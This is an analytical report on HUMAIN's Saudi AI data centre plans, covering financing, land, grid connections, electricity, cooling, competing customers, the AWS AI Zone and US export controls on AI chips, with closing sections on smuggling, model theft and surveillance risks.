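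HUMAIN also spends money outside its data centres. Its November 2025 agreement with Elon Musk's xAI covered 500 megawatts of power and $3 billion in equity, according to IT Business Net's *Gigawatts Are Announced. Megawatts Must Be Energized* (2026), a paid newswire article. HUMAIN invested the $3 billion, more than Aramco's entire cash contribution, in early 2026.

PIF may not cover the difference. Kurt Davis Jr of the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal said PIF had been explicit that its companies "must reduce their draw on the sovereign" (Hancock, 2026, *Saudi's Humain turns to outside investment*). Amin wants to list HUMAIN's shares in Saudi Arabia and New York by 2029, and the company is trying to raise a $2.5 billion fund for data centres. Davis thought a listing would make borrowing cheaper, but noted that if it happened in 2029, public investors would buy in before most of the construction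 money had been spent.

Another partner, the data centre company AirTrunk, could share the cost. Bloomberg Government's *Blackstone, Riyadh’s Humain Ink $3 Billion Data Center Deal* (2025) reported that AirTrunk, owned by the investment firm Blackstone and a Canadian pension fund, would work with HUMAIN on Saudi data centres, with an initial investment of about $3 billion.

### The November 2026 loans

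Most of the money will have to be borrowed. Alvarez & Marsal estimated that Saudi Arabia's AI and cloud expansion would need up to $42 billion by 2030, including $32 billion of debt, even if developers completed only about half the capacity they had announced. At the same ratio, HUMAIN would need about $23 billion in loans to finance $30 billion of buildings.

Its first known loans for this purpose come from the National Infrastructure Fund, or Infra, a state lender. In January 2026 the two announced a framework of up to $1.2 billion for up to 250 megawatts. Their own statement, in SpaceDaily's *Press Release from Business Wire* (2026), called the terms "non-binding". (IT Business Net's figure of $12 billion for this framework is ten times too high.)

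On 8 November, HUMAIN and Infra signed two loan agreements for a little over half of that amount. CairoScene's *Saudi Arabia's Infra & HUMAIN Sign $667 Million AI Financing Deals* (2026) gives the details:

- Up to 1.1 billion riyals ($293 million) to buy and install GPUs, for about 25 megawatts of IT load.
- Up to 1.4 billion riyals ($373 million) for substations, transmission lines and grid connections, sized for future data centres with up to one gigawatt of IT load.

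Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026) gives the same total and describes the agreements as the first under Infra's programme for AI data centres. The interest rate, the repayment period and the amount HUMAIN has drawn are not public, according to Nexithon Technologies' blog post *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026).

The GPU loan is probably too small to pay for all the GPUs. It comes to $11.7 million per megawatt, while the chips and the equipment around them cost roughly $40 million per megawatt at the prices above. HUMAIN would have to find about 70% of the money elsewhere, although cheaper chips would narrow the gap.

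The grid loan is only slightly larger than the GPU loan but covers 40 times as many megawatts, because substations and power lines cost under $400,000 per megawatt here, a very small part of the price of an AI data centre. They take years to install, though, and HUMAIN would lose far more by leaving finished buildings without electricity than by building a substation too early. The one gigawatt is the capacity of the grid connection, and HUMAIN has yet to finance most of the data centres that would use it.

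Nexithon Technologies reports that Infra's loans require a project to have customers for at least half of its capacity, either under contract or in advanced negotiations, by the time the financing closes. Infra also wants data centres that operators can maintain without shutting them down, and it sets a target for energy efficiency.

### Land and the connection to the grid

HUMAIN has secured 211 plots of land around the kingdom, according to MEA Tech Watch's *Humain Secures 211 Land Plots in Saudi Arabia for Gigawatt-Scale AI Expansion*. Amin said that spreading sites out would reduce risk and allow several fibre-optic routes. Few of the plots are likely to become data centres soon, since each one needs its own power supply, cooling and customers, which are harder to secure than land.

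The power supply takes longer. A developer first asks the electricity company to study whether the local network can carry the extra load. The company then reviews its available capacity and agrees on a connection point. The next step is the substation, where transformers reduce the high voltage of the transmission lines to a level the site can use. The company tests the finished connection before switching on the supply.

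IT Business Net puts the wait for new transformers at two to four years worldwide. A transformer ordered in December 2026 would arrive between late 2028 and late 2030, too late or nearly too late for a site due by 2028. The AI Zone would need equipment that someone has already ordered, or a substation with spare capacity. Finding such a substation is realistic for 50 megawatts in a city as large as Riyadh, but not for a gigawatt.

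HUMAIN's larger sites need new grid equipment, and there are signs of progress. In the first half of 2026, tenders went out for two substations and a bulk supply point, a large connection to the transmission network, rated at 2,000 megavolt-amperes. For a data centre, one megavolt-ampere supplies a little under one megawatt, so the supply point would be enough for about one gigawatt of computers and their cooling, with spare capacity in case a transformer failed. Its capacity also fits the size of Infra's grid loan, although the loan may be for different equipment.

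### What HUMAIN has built

HUMAIN has been serving AI models from inside Saudi Arabia since 2025. RCR Wireless' *Humain to launch DCs with US chips in early 2026* described two of OpenAI's openly available models running there on chips from the American company Groq. On 31 August 2026, the day of AWS's announcement, the chip company AMD, the network equipment maker Cisco and HUMAIN said a larger system was also live. Telecompaper's *AMD, Cisco and Humain say Saudi AI infrastructure goes live* reported that this system used AMD's MI355X GPUs and was already serving customers in Saudi Arabia and abroad.

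The size of these installations is unclear. HUMAIN had expected its first Riyadh and Dammam data centres to open in the second quarter of 2026 with 100 megawatts each, according to MEA Tech Watch, but it does not appear to have announced that either one reached that capacity. The AMD system could be in one of them. Saudi data centres had a combined capacity of 440 megawatts at the end of 2025 and 467 megawatts in the first quarter of 2026, according to official figures quoted by IT Business Net. The 27-megawatt increase is too small to include a 100-megawatt opening by the end of March.

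HUMAIN's largest known building contract is with Al Moammar Information Systems, a Saudi technology contractor. Nexithon Technologies reports that HUMAIN expanded the contract from 50 to 250 megawatts, for more than 8.77 billion riyals ($2.3 billion). It also reports that the engineering company Edarat has a $52.7 million contract to design and supervise the extra 200 megawatts. The Al Moammar contract may cover the Riyadh and Dammam sites, so its 250 megawatts could overlap with their capacity.

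HUMAIN and DataVolt, a Saudi data centre developer, are building 100 megawatts of data centre capacity at Oxagon, an industrial city in the NEOM development on the Red Sea. Construction began in August 2026, and the capacity is planned for 2028. NEOM's *HUMAIN partners with DataVolt to jointly develop 100MW* (2026) describes it as part of a 360-megawatt first phase on a campus that DataVolt eventually wants to expand to 1.5 gigawatts.

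In February 2025, NEOM and DataVolt agreed on a first phase of 1.5 gigawatts at Oxagon by 2028, according to MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026). The companies now expect to have 100 megawatts available that year, one fifteenth of the original figure. HUMAIN was not a party to the 2025 agreement, so DataVolt and NEOM bear most of the responsibility for the expected shortfall.

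HUMAIN's biggest project is a planned six-gigawatt campus at Al-Saad, about 130 kilometres east of Riyadh. MEED Projects' *Humain* (2026), a construction database entry last updated in May, lists a 24-square-kilometre site with six one-gigawatt plots, two of them in the first phase. The budget is $47.9 billion, or about $8 million per megawatt, which is too little to include the chips. The entry recorded no construction progress and gave a completion date of November 2029. That is about five years before HUMAIN's own target date for six gigawatts, so the entry's date may be for only part of the campus.

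HUMAIN has since chosen a contractor for the campus infrastructure. MEED's *Contractor wins 6GW data centre campus infrastructure* (2026) reported in September that the work would proceed through "early contractor involvement", in which a contractor joins during the design stage and helps work out the method and cost, usually before the two sides agree on a final price. The contract advances the project but does not commit HUMAIN to six gigawatts of data centres.

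The first Al-Saad data centre is much smaller. In October, HUMAIN invited bids for a 100-megawatt facility with an option to expand it to 200 megawatts, according to MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026). The winner would design and build the facility and buy its equipment for an estimated $1 billion. That is $10 million per megawatt, close to the $9.4 million in the Al Moammar contract.

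| Project | Megawatts | Position in early December 2026 | Target date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD and Cisco system | Unclear | Operating by August 2026 | Met |
| First Riyadh and Dammam sites | 100 each | Full opening not confirmed | Second quarter of 2026 |
| Al Moammar contract | 250 | Contract signed | Unclear |
| Oxagon, with DataVolt | 100 | Under construction since August 2026 | 2028 |
| First Al-Saad data centre | 100, with an option for 200 | Out to tender since October 2026 | Unclear |
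| Whole Al-Saad campus | 6,000 | Infrastructure contractor chosen in September 2026 | November 2029 |
| xAI data centre | At least 500 | Announced in November 2025 | Unclear |
| Joint venture with center3, a data centre company owned by stc | Up to 1,000 | Announced in December 2025 | Unclear |
| Joint venture with AMD and Cisco | Up to 1,000 | Announced | 2030 |
| AI Zone, with AWS | Up to 50 | Announced, with no site named | 2028 |
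| All Saudi data centres | 467 | Operating in the first quarter of 2026 | Met |

Adding up the rows would give a misleading total because several projects may share the same buildings. For instance, xAI could rent part of the Al-Saad campus.

The same applies to chip deals. The law firm Covington (2025), which advised the American chip company Qualcomm, described a plan for 200 megawatts of Qualcomm's AI racks starting in 2026, and MEA Tech Watch reported that HUMAIN had begun installing them. The 84-megawatt Nvidia expansion was due to start in the fourth quarter of 2026, according to EconoTimes. Both projects need data centre space and US export licences.

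### Where the AI Zone might be

AWS and HUMAIN have not publicly linked the AI Zone to any of these sites. In November 2025, Amazon described the zone only as a data centre facility in Riyadh. That rules out Oxagon, which is on the other side of the country, and Dammam, on the Gulf coast.

The first Riyadh data centre and the Al Moammar project, if it is in Riyadh, are the most plausible existing options for the AI Zone, because work on them started earliest. The new Al-Saad facility is also possible, since MEED calls it a Riyadh data centre in its headline despite the distance from the city, and AWS could do the same. But if HUMAIN awards that contract in early 2027 and construction takes 18 to 24 months, the building would be ready between mid-2028 and early 2029. Installing and testing the computers would take more time, so even a short delay could push the AI Zone past 2028.

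AWS could also use its own building or rent one from another company. HUMAIN's construction record would then matter much less, but its finances would still matter if it had to pay for the chips.

### Electricity for 50 megawatts

Running the AI Zone would take between about 350 and 500 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year. Both estimates assume the load averages 80% of the maximum. The higher one also uses Infra's efficiency target for data centres, a power usage effectiveness of 1.4 or better. This is the site's total power divided by the power that reaches the computers, so at 1.4, cooling and other overheads add 40% to the computers' power use.

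| Meaning of "50 megawatts" | Average power for the site | Electricity per year | Cost at 0.18 riyals per kWh | Cost at 0.30 riyals per kWh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole site | 40 MW | 350 GWh | $17 million | $28 million |
| Computers alone | 56 MW | 491 GWh | $24 million | $39 million |

The two prices are the standard tariffs that the Saudi government introduced in 2018, equal to 4.8 US cents for industry and 8 US cents for large commercial customers. The price for the AI Zone is not public, and a large customer could negotiate a different one.

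Electricity is a small part of the total cost at either price. Owning and running 50 megawatts of GB300 GPUs would cost roughly $480 million a year, and electricity for the computers alone would make up 5% to 8% of that. The difference between the two tariffs is about $16 million a year, or 3% of the total. Alvarez & Marsal considered the cost and availability of power an advantage for Saudi Arabia. Availability probably matters more, because a two-year wait for a connection could easily decide where a company puts its chips, which a few cents per kilowatt-hour will rarely do.

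Saudi Arabia generates enough electricity for the AI Zone. The grid delivered 160.5 terawatt-hours in the first half of 2025, according to IT Business Net, a rate of about 321 a year. The AI Zone would add 0.15% to the annual figure. HUMAIN's full three gigawatts would add about 9% on the same assumptions, which would probably require new power stations. Data centres also need the most cooling on summer afternoons, when millions of home air conditioners are straining the grid.

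Natural gas supplies roughly three-fifths of Saudi electricity and oil most of the rest. Solar power is growing quickly, and the government wants renewables to supply about half by 2030. At about 0.6 kilograms of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, a reasonable estimate for the current mix, the AI Zone would cause up to 300,000 tonnes of emissions a year. NEOM expects the Oxagon data centre to use some renewable energy, but has not specified how much. A solar-powered data centre would also need batteries, wind power or the grid to run at night.

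### Cooling and water in Riyadh

Nearly all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat, which the cooling system has to move outdoors. In Riyadh, operators can use less electricity for cooling if they use more water, and vice versa.

Evaporation is the efficient way to cool a data centre. A cooling tower sprays warm water into moving air, where some of it evaporates and cools the rest. Riyadh's summer air is hot but very dry, so this works well there. It works less well in Dammam and Oxagon, where the coastal air is more humid.

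The drawback of evaporative cooling is the amount of water it uses. Evaporating one litre removes about 0.67 kilowatt-hours of heat. If the AI Zone's computers used an average of 40 megawatts, they would produce 350 million kilowatt-hours of heat a year. Removing all of it by evaporation would take about 520 million litres of water, or 1.4 million litres a day. The operator would need more than that because it also has to drain and replace some of the water regularly to stop salts from building up.

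Riyadh has no river, and much of its drinking water is desalinated seawater pumped more than 400 kilometres inland from the Gulf coast. Treated wastewater would be a better source for cooling if the site could get enough of it.

The alternative is a closed system, which circulates the same water through pipes and cools it with fans or chillers. It uses very little water but more electricity, especially on summer afternoons. Many newer AI data centres use closed systems, and water shortages make one likely in Riyadh. AWS and HUMAIN have not announced a cooling design or published an estimate of water use for the AI Zone.

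If the 50 megawatts covers the whole site and overheads match Infra's target, only about 36 megawatts would be left for computers. That would be enough for roughly 11,500 GPUs at the average power per GPU of HUMAIN's October mix.

### Who else wants the capacity

HUMAIN has announced at least 850 megawatts for four customers other than AWS. xAI accounts for at least 500 megawatts. Together AI, an American company that rents out AI computing, would take up to 250 megawatts, starting in 2027. The unnamed US customer in the Nvidia deal and the AI cloud company Nebius account for up to 50 megawatts each.

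The Nebius agreement is less certain than some headlines suggested. Telecompaper's *Nebius signs up for Humain, DataVolt project at Oxagon mega campus* described a "preliminary framework agreement", while Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain’s first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* (2026) presented the deal as final. Nebius would take up to half of Oxagon's first 100 megawatts. That matches Infra's requirement for customer commitments, so even a preliminary agreement could help the developers if they applied to Infra for a loan.

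HUMAIN also plans to create some of its own demand. Amin has described a venture capital fund of $10 billion or more that would invest only in companies that agree to use Saudi data centres for some of their computing or to employ people in the kingdom. Mohammed Soliman of the advisory firm McLarty Associates told Hancock that this was "industrial policy in a venture wrapper". The fund could fill data centres, but a customer that comes in return for investment is weaker evidence of demand than one that chose Riyadh over other places.

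With AWS, the announced total is at least 900 megawatts. HUMAIN's building projects that are under contract, under construction or out to tender total about 450 megawatts, excluding the Riyadh and Dammam sites, which may be part of the Al Moammar contract. Some of these customers will therefore have to wait for projects that HUMAIN has not started, or will take less capacity than announced.

AWS should be among the first tenants to get capacity from HUMAIN. It wants 50 megawatts, a tenth of what xAI wants, and lenders like tenants that can clearly afford to pay for years. HUMAIN would also be embarrassed to let down its "preferred AI partner". But HUMAIN has invested in xAI, and it would lose less revenue by delaying AWS's 50-megawatt project than xAI's 500-megawatt one.

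### How much HUMAIN is likely to deliver

HUMAIN has turned some of its preliminary agreements into firm ones. The Aramco deal began as a non-binding term sheet in October 2025, according to Al-Eqtisadiah's *"أرامكو" تكمل الاستحواذ على 49% من "هيوماين" بضخ 9.9 مليار ريال* (2026), and closed about a year later. The Infra framework led to signed loans in less than ten months. Two state institutions and the country's richest company now have money at stake, and the government would probably rescue HUMAIN rather than let it fail.

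The Saudi market also has room for more data centres. Alvarez & Marsal counted 12 watts of data centre capacity per person in Saudi Arabia, against about 50 in the United Arab Emirates and the United States. The country's total capacity grew almost sevenfold between 2021 and early 2026, so Saudi builders and the electricity company have recent experience building and powering data centres. HUMAIN told Bloomberg that it was still on schedule despite the war with Iran.

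HUMAIN's targets have grown faster than its data centres. In September 2026, it was still aiming for 1.9 gigawatts by 2030. By November, its target was three gigawatts, twice Saudi Arabia's national target of 1.5 gigawatts for 2030. HUMAIN may be counting assets from Aramco or using a different definition, but neither would explain an increase of more than half in two months.

The required pace is the biggest reason to doubt that HUMAIN will reach its target of three gigawatts by the end of 2030. Starting from a small base, it would have to add about 750 megawatts a year, eight times the roughly 94 megawatts a year that all Saudi data centre operators together added between the end of 2021 and early 2026. American companies have built that fast, but with far more money and with customers already committed. HUMAIN will probably miss the target by a wide margin, though several hundred megawatts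 by 2030 would still be a considerable achievement.

The AI Zone is much easier to build because it needs only 50 megawatts, half the capacity of the building under way at Oxagon and a fifth of the capacity in the Al Moammar contract. HUMAIN could miss its 2030 target by 90% and still have enough capacity for AWS. The more immediate problem is that the AI Zone has no named site. If it needs a new building, construction will have to start by about early 2027 to leave time to install the computers before the end of 2028.

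## US export licences for the chips

Almost every AI chip planned for Riyadh needs an export licence from the US Commerce Department, even if an American company such as AWS owns it. In November 2025, the department allowed HUMAIN to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 GPUs. That is enough for the AI Zone, but HUMAIN's other Nvidia plans could use up the whole amount. AWS does not appear to have announced a licence of its own.

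### Which chips need a licence

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the chip rules and issues the licences. It ranks chips by total processing performance, which is how many trillion calculations a chip can do per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. A GB300 can do about 15,000 trillion calculations per second with 4-bit numbers, so its score is about 60,000. The most tightly controlled class of data centre chips starts at 4,800. The controls also cover some slower chips and the servers that contain them, as the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) explains.

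Amazon does not appear to have published an official classification for Trainium, but the chip's speed puts it well above the export-control threshold. The table gives rough scores based on the manufacturers' published speeds.

| Chip | Approximate score | Equivalent in GB300s |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Vera Rubin | 140,000 | 2.3 |
| Nvidia GB300 | 60,000 | 1 |
| AMD MI355X | 40,000 | 0.67 |
| Trainium3 | 20,000 | 0.33 |
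| Trainium2 | 10,700 | 0.18 |

Factories in Taiwan make most of these chips using American technology, so US law applies to them. A shipment straight from Taipei to Riyadh needs the same licence as one from California.

Whether the chips need a licence also depends on their destination. BIS enforces the licence requirement for three groups of countries, apart from close allies, according to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). Saudi Arabia is in one of those groups, D:4, which BIS created to control missile technology. Freifeld (2026) reported in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* that Saudi Arabia is not among the favoured allies.

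The ordinary processors that run databases and websites fall far below the threshold, so the cloud region can open in December without AI chip licences. AWS would still need licences for any accelerators it installs there to run Bedrock.

### From the application to the inspection

The exporter normally applies for the licence. For a sale to HUMAIN, that could be Nvidia or the company that builds the servers. The application lists the chips, their number and value, the buyer, the people who will use them, the address and the purpose.

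BIS shares the application with the Departments of Defense, State and Energy. Officials check who owns the buyer, whether the site is secure, and whether the chips could reach China or a foreign military. They also look for implausible quantities, such as 10,000 GPUs for a building with power for 2,000. If the departments disagree, the application goes to more senior committees and, rarely, to the president. The process is supposed to take no more than 90 days, but some AI chip applications have taken much longer.

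A licence limits the number of chips, usually lasts four years, and can restrict who uses them or set other conditions. HUMAIN's approval depends on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", according to the US Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. The department did not list the requirements, but said its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was discussing them with the company and would monitor compliance.

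A January 2026 BIS rule on chip exports to China, published in the Federal Register, requires the recipient to screen its customers and prevent unauthorised remote access. HUMAIN's licence terms probably include similar requirements, along with physical security and regular reports on where the chips are.

BIS can check some of this from paperwork, since exporters file an electronic record of each shipment and keep their documents for five years. It can also send officers to count the chips and compare serial numbers, and it has an export control officer in the UAE who can easily travel to Riyadh.

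Deliberately violating US export law can bring up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. Losing access to future chips would be a bigger threat to HUMAIN than the fine, because a data centre that cannot replace its chips becomes uncompetitive within a few years.

In 2024, BIS introduced an alternative under which a data centre operator could go through a strict security review once and then receive many shipments with one general authorisation, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Neither AWS nor HUMAIN appears to have announced such an authorisation for a Saudi site.

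### When AWS owns the chips

AWS would still need a licence if it owned and ran the chips itself. Under US law, sending equipment abroad is an export even when the sender keeps ownership, so moving a rack from Amazon's warehouse to its data centre in Riyadh counts as one.

The United States has exempted American companies from this requirement in some countries, but not in Saudi Arabia. In July 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave Amazon and seven other American companies licence-free access to AI chips in the UAE. In November, it began requiring licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempted companies headquartered in the United States if the exporter files certain reports. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) limits that exemption to the five countries.

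AWS should get a licence more easily than HUMAIN would. US officials know the company, which has run secure data centres for American government agencies for years, and they can punish it in the US if it breaks the licence's terms.

Ownership also affects whose licence covers the AI Zone. The November 2025 approval allows HUMAIN to purchase chips. If HUMAIN bought the Nvidia GPUs and AWS ran them, they would probably count towards HUMAIN's allowance of 35,000. If AWS bought them, it would probably need a separate licence, and HUMAIN could save its allowance for other customers. Trainium chips are more likely to need an AWS licence, because Amazon normally keeps them and rents them out.

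The UAE exemption gives AWS a reason to put chips there first. AWS could send 10,000 GB300s to Abu Dhabi without a BIS licence, but would need one to move even a single chip on to Riyadh. The exemption removes months of uncertainty from a project in the UAE, though it does not make the country safer or its data centres cheaper.

### From a worldwide quota to the HUMAIN approval

Saudi Arabia has needed licences for advanced AI chips since 2023. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration tried to replace country-by-country decisions with a worldwide system, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It put Saudi Arabia in a middle tier of countries, each of which could import at most the computing power of about 50,000 of Nvidia's older H100 chips, or 13,000 GB300s, by the end of 2027.

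Approved companies could go beyond that limit. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, American and some allied companies could apply for a single authorisation to build data centres around the world, while companies like HUMAIN would need one for each country. This would have given a clear advantage to AWS, which could have put up to 7% of its AI computing power in Saudi Arabia, easily enough for the AI Zone's 50 megawatts.

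The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. AWS and HUMAIN announced the AI Zone the same day, during President Trump's visit to Riyadh. Withdrawing the rule removed the quota but left the 2023 licence requirement in place, so the AI Zone still needed a licence.

HUMAIN received its approval on 19 November 2025, according to *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia* (Soliman, 2026). AWS and HUMAIN announced their plan for up to 150,000 accelerators the same day. The US allowed the UAE company G42 the same amount as HUMAIN. Middle East AI News called this a "significant policy shift" from the Biden years. The description is accurate, because HUMAIN alone could now buy almost three times as much computing power as the Diffusion Rule's basic limit for all of Saudi Arabia.

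G42 no longer needs licences for chips in the UAE, at least until April 2027, but HUMAIN still needs them in Saudi Arabia. BIS justified the UAE's new status partly by citing the country's role in the American campaign against Iran and its system for controlling sensitive trade. Saudi Arabia could ask for similar treatment, but no such change appears to have been announced.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

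For most of the AI boom, US export rules covered chips but not renting them over the internet. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, traces this to a 2009 opinion by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) that cloud computing was outside the export rules. A Chinese company needed a licence to receive an advanced chip anywhere in the world, as BIS (2026) confirmed in May, but it could generally rent the same chip in another country unless the data centre's licence prohibited it.

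BIS narrowed this gap on 19 November 2026. A data centre anywhere in the world now needs a licence if its advanced chips will supply "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as a combined score of 12 million. That is about 200 GB300s, or fewer than three full racks.

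The rule also applies if a data centre takes on such customers after its chips arrive. Data centres that already serve them above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. BIS exempts systems that recommend products or videos, which it considers less dangerous.

The difficult part for AWS may be how BIS adds up computing power. BIS can count several data centres as one if they share work over a network, and AWS links its regions. A Chinese company using 50 GB300s in each of five countries could therefore exceed the threshold even though no single site did. AWS may have to track such customers across its whole network. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies raise the problem with BIS before comments close in January.

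The rule might also affect HUMAIN's newest language model. If MiniMax, the Chinese company behind the model, trained or improved it on HUMAIN chips in Saudi Arabia equivalent to more than 200 GB300s, the work might need a licence. HUMAIN does not appear to have disclosed where the training took place, and the training may have used other chips. It is also unclear whether the rule would apply, since MiniMax would be doing the work for a Saudi customer.

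The Commerce Department may have less control over chip policy than its role in issuing licences suggests. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote the November rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The White House could easily end up deciding a large Saudi application.

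Congress has also tried to change the rules. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 to give Commerce explicit power over rented computing. BIS based its November rule on its existing power over the chips themselves, which suggests that the bill had not become law by then. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, was meant to make advanced chips report their location. That would make it much easier to check that HUMAIN's GPUs were still in Saudi Arabia.

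Congress is likely to apply more pressure. House Democrats are seeking records on how officials handled a suspected chip diversion case in Singapore, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). The case does not involve Saudi Arabia, but officials criticised for missing one diversion may be slower to approve other large exports.

### Whether the approved amount is enough

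The approval covers more than enough chips for the AI Zone if HUMAIN uses it for nothing else. Bloomberg's *US Approval for Advanced Chips Boosts UAE, Saudi AI Ambitions* (2025) described the 35,000 limit in terms of computing power, so newer chips should use it up faster. The next table converts the main plans into equivalent numbers of GB300s by processing score.

| Plan | Number of chips | Equivalent in GB300s |
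|---|---|---|
| AI Zone with only GB300s | 23,500 | 23,500 |
| AI Zone with the mix of Nvidia chips in HUMAIN's October deal | 16,100 | 33,000 |
| AI Zone with half its power for that mix and half for Trainium3 | 24,700 | 22,000 |
| HUMAIN's October deal with Nvidia | 27,000 | 55,000 |
| Approved for HUMAIN in November 2025 | Depends on the type | 35,000 |

The October deal alone exceeds the approved amount by more than half, because most of its GPUs are Vera Rubins. If BIS counted only the number of chips, the deal would fit, but only 8,000 chips would remain for the AI Zone, about half of what it needs. Part of the deal may have a separate licence, since most of the deal's capacity is for an American customer.

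HUMAIN's other customers would need far more GPUs. At 3.1 kilowatts per GPU, xAI's 500 megawatts would power about 160,000. The AMD phase of up to 250 megawatts, due to start in 2027, could power another 80,000.

As of early December 2026, no larger approval appears to be public, but HUMAIN may already have further approvals. US law generally keeps licence applications confidential, and companies often say nothing until a deal is ready to announce. The Commerce Department also said in November 2025 that it would continue to support AI exports to Saudi Arabia.

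Actual deliveries are even harder to establish. The clearest evidence is the AMD system that was running by the end of August. Its MI355X chips are far above the licence threshold, so at least some licensed American chips have reached the country. It is not public how many there are or whether they count towards HUMAIN's 35,000. Nvidia deliveries are planned, but no large one has been confirmed.

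The AI Zone still has time to get a licence. The current president's term runs until January 2029, so the chips for a 2028 opening could arrive under the administration that approved HUMAIN's purchase. But BIS can suspend a licence at any time, and a scandal over diverted chips or a quarrel with Riyadh could quickly change its position.

### Keeping the Gulf on American technology

The main argument for the exports is that Saudi Arabia will build AI data centres anyway, and the United States is better off supplying them. David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, argued in 2025 that refusing to supply Gulf countries would push them towards China's Huawei. The Commerce Department said the approvals would promote "continued American AI dominance". Soliman, writing for the Middle East Institute, describes the approvals as part of a policy of "Compute Diplomacy", in which Washington uses access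 to chips to strengthen alliances.

The evidence that Huawei could have replaced Nvidia was weak in 2025. In June, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 advanced AI chips that year and would sell most of them in China. HUMAIN could have bought some, but probably not enough for its plans. Chinese production has probably grown since, so the case that Huawei could replace Nvidia may be stronger for the chips HUMAIN wants in 2028.

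Selling American chips to HUMAIN has not stopped it from using Chinese software. HUMAIN has bought hardware from several American companies, as US officials hoped, but it went to the Chinese company MiniMax for its largest language model.

The better argument is that HUMAIN needs new American chips every few years, which gives Washington regular opportunities to set conditions and check whether the company has kept them. That works only if officials are willing to refuse the next order. The Washington Institute's *Semiconductors, AI, and the Gulf* (2024) described options ranging from permissive to restrictive. Licences with strict conditions are a sensible middle course if BIS has the staff to enforce them.

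### Smuggling and Chinese users

Critics in both American parties worry that the chips will help China. John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House committee on China, warned in May 2025 that Gulf chip deals could give Beijing an opening. The Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren objected in July 2026 to the UAE rule that gives G42 licence-free access, citing "reported concerns about the diversion of sensitive technology to China". No public case of diversion appears to involve HUMAIN.

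Chip smuggling is well established. Grunewald and Fist estimated in a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because smugglers hide their sales. Nvidia's Jensen Huang said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of diversion, but has since acknowledged smuggling to China in testimony to Congress, according to AFP's *Nvidia chief admits chip smuggling to China* (2026).

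Sacks replied that modern AI systems are two-ton racks about eight feet tall, so an inspector can simply visit and count them. That is a good answer for the GB300 racks planned for the AI Zone, especially if AWS runs the building. It is less convincing for the first phase of HUMAIN's October deal, which uses smaller eight-GPU servers that a few people could load into a van. Regular inspections would still reveal missing servers, though perhaps only after they had reached China.

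Remote use is the more realistic risk, because the chips don't have to leave the data centre. A Chinese company could rent them through a subsidiary in Dubai or a middleman with no visible link to China. The November rule requires data centre operators to investigate who owns and controls their customers, which is hard when the customer is a new company with nominee directors.

The threshold at least limits what a company could do without a licence. Using 200 GB300s at 40% of their maximum speed, a company would need about six years to train Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. It could still train smaller models or run existing ones for many users. It could also get more computing power by splitting its work among unconnected providers, each of which might see only its own small part.

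### Stolen models and the American lead

A model is much easier to steal than the chips that run it. A trillion-parameter model takes up about 500 gigabytes, which fits on a drive the size of a bank card. A thief with a copy could run the model without paying to train it, and could remove its safety restrictions.

A 2024 report by Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, identified 38 ways to steal a model's parameters, ranging from bribing employees to breaking into the building. RAND judged that stopping the most capable governments would require security well beyond what AI companies then had, including at their American sites. Moving a model to Riyadh would add local staff, a foreign legal system and another building to protect.

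The Diffusion Rule would have required a licence to send the parameters of the most powerful closed models to many countries. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) never enforced that requirement and formally removed it in November 2026. Protection of the parameters now depends mainly on the security conditions in the chip licences and on the developers, who have a strong commercial reason not to lose their models.

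The risk of model theft in the AI Zone depends on which models AWS puts there. Nobody would gain from stealing ALLAM's 7B version, since anyone can download it, but Anthropic's or OpenAI's leading model would be an attractive target. AWS could reduce the risk by keeping such models in other regions, although Saudi customers would then lose local processing.

Some critics also fear that the Gulf could weaken the American lead in computing power. The AI Zone is too small to affect that lead much. HUMAIN's three-gigawatt target is a more serious concern because it could mean almost a million GPUs.

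Supporters reply that American companies would own or rent much of that capacity, so it would add to American computing power rather than compete with it. That is true as long as relations stay good. In a crisis, the Saudi government could seize the buildings or cut off their electricity, while the United States could only stop sending replacements and software updates. When chips are scarce, sending GPUs to Riyadh also leaves fewer for American data centres.

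### Surveillance

The human rights argument is about how the Saudi government, which has a record of imprisoning critics, could lawfully use the chips. In 2018, Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, found that an operator linked to Saudi Arabia had put spyware on the phone of Omar Abdulaziz, a Saudi dissident in Canada. Language models could make monitoring much cheaper, because they can read Arabic dialects and pick out sarcasm or coded criticism that a search for banned words would miss.

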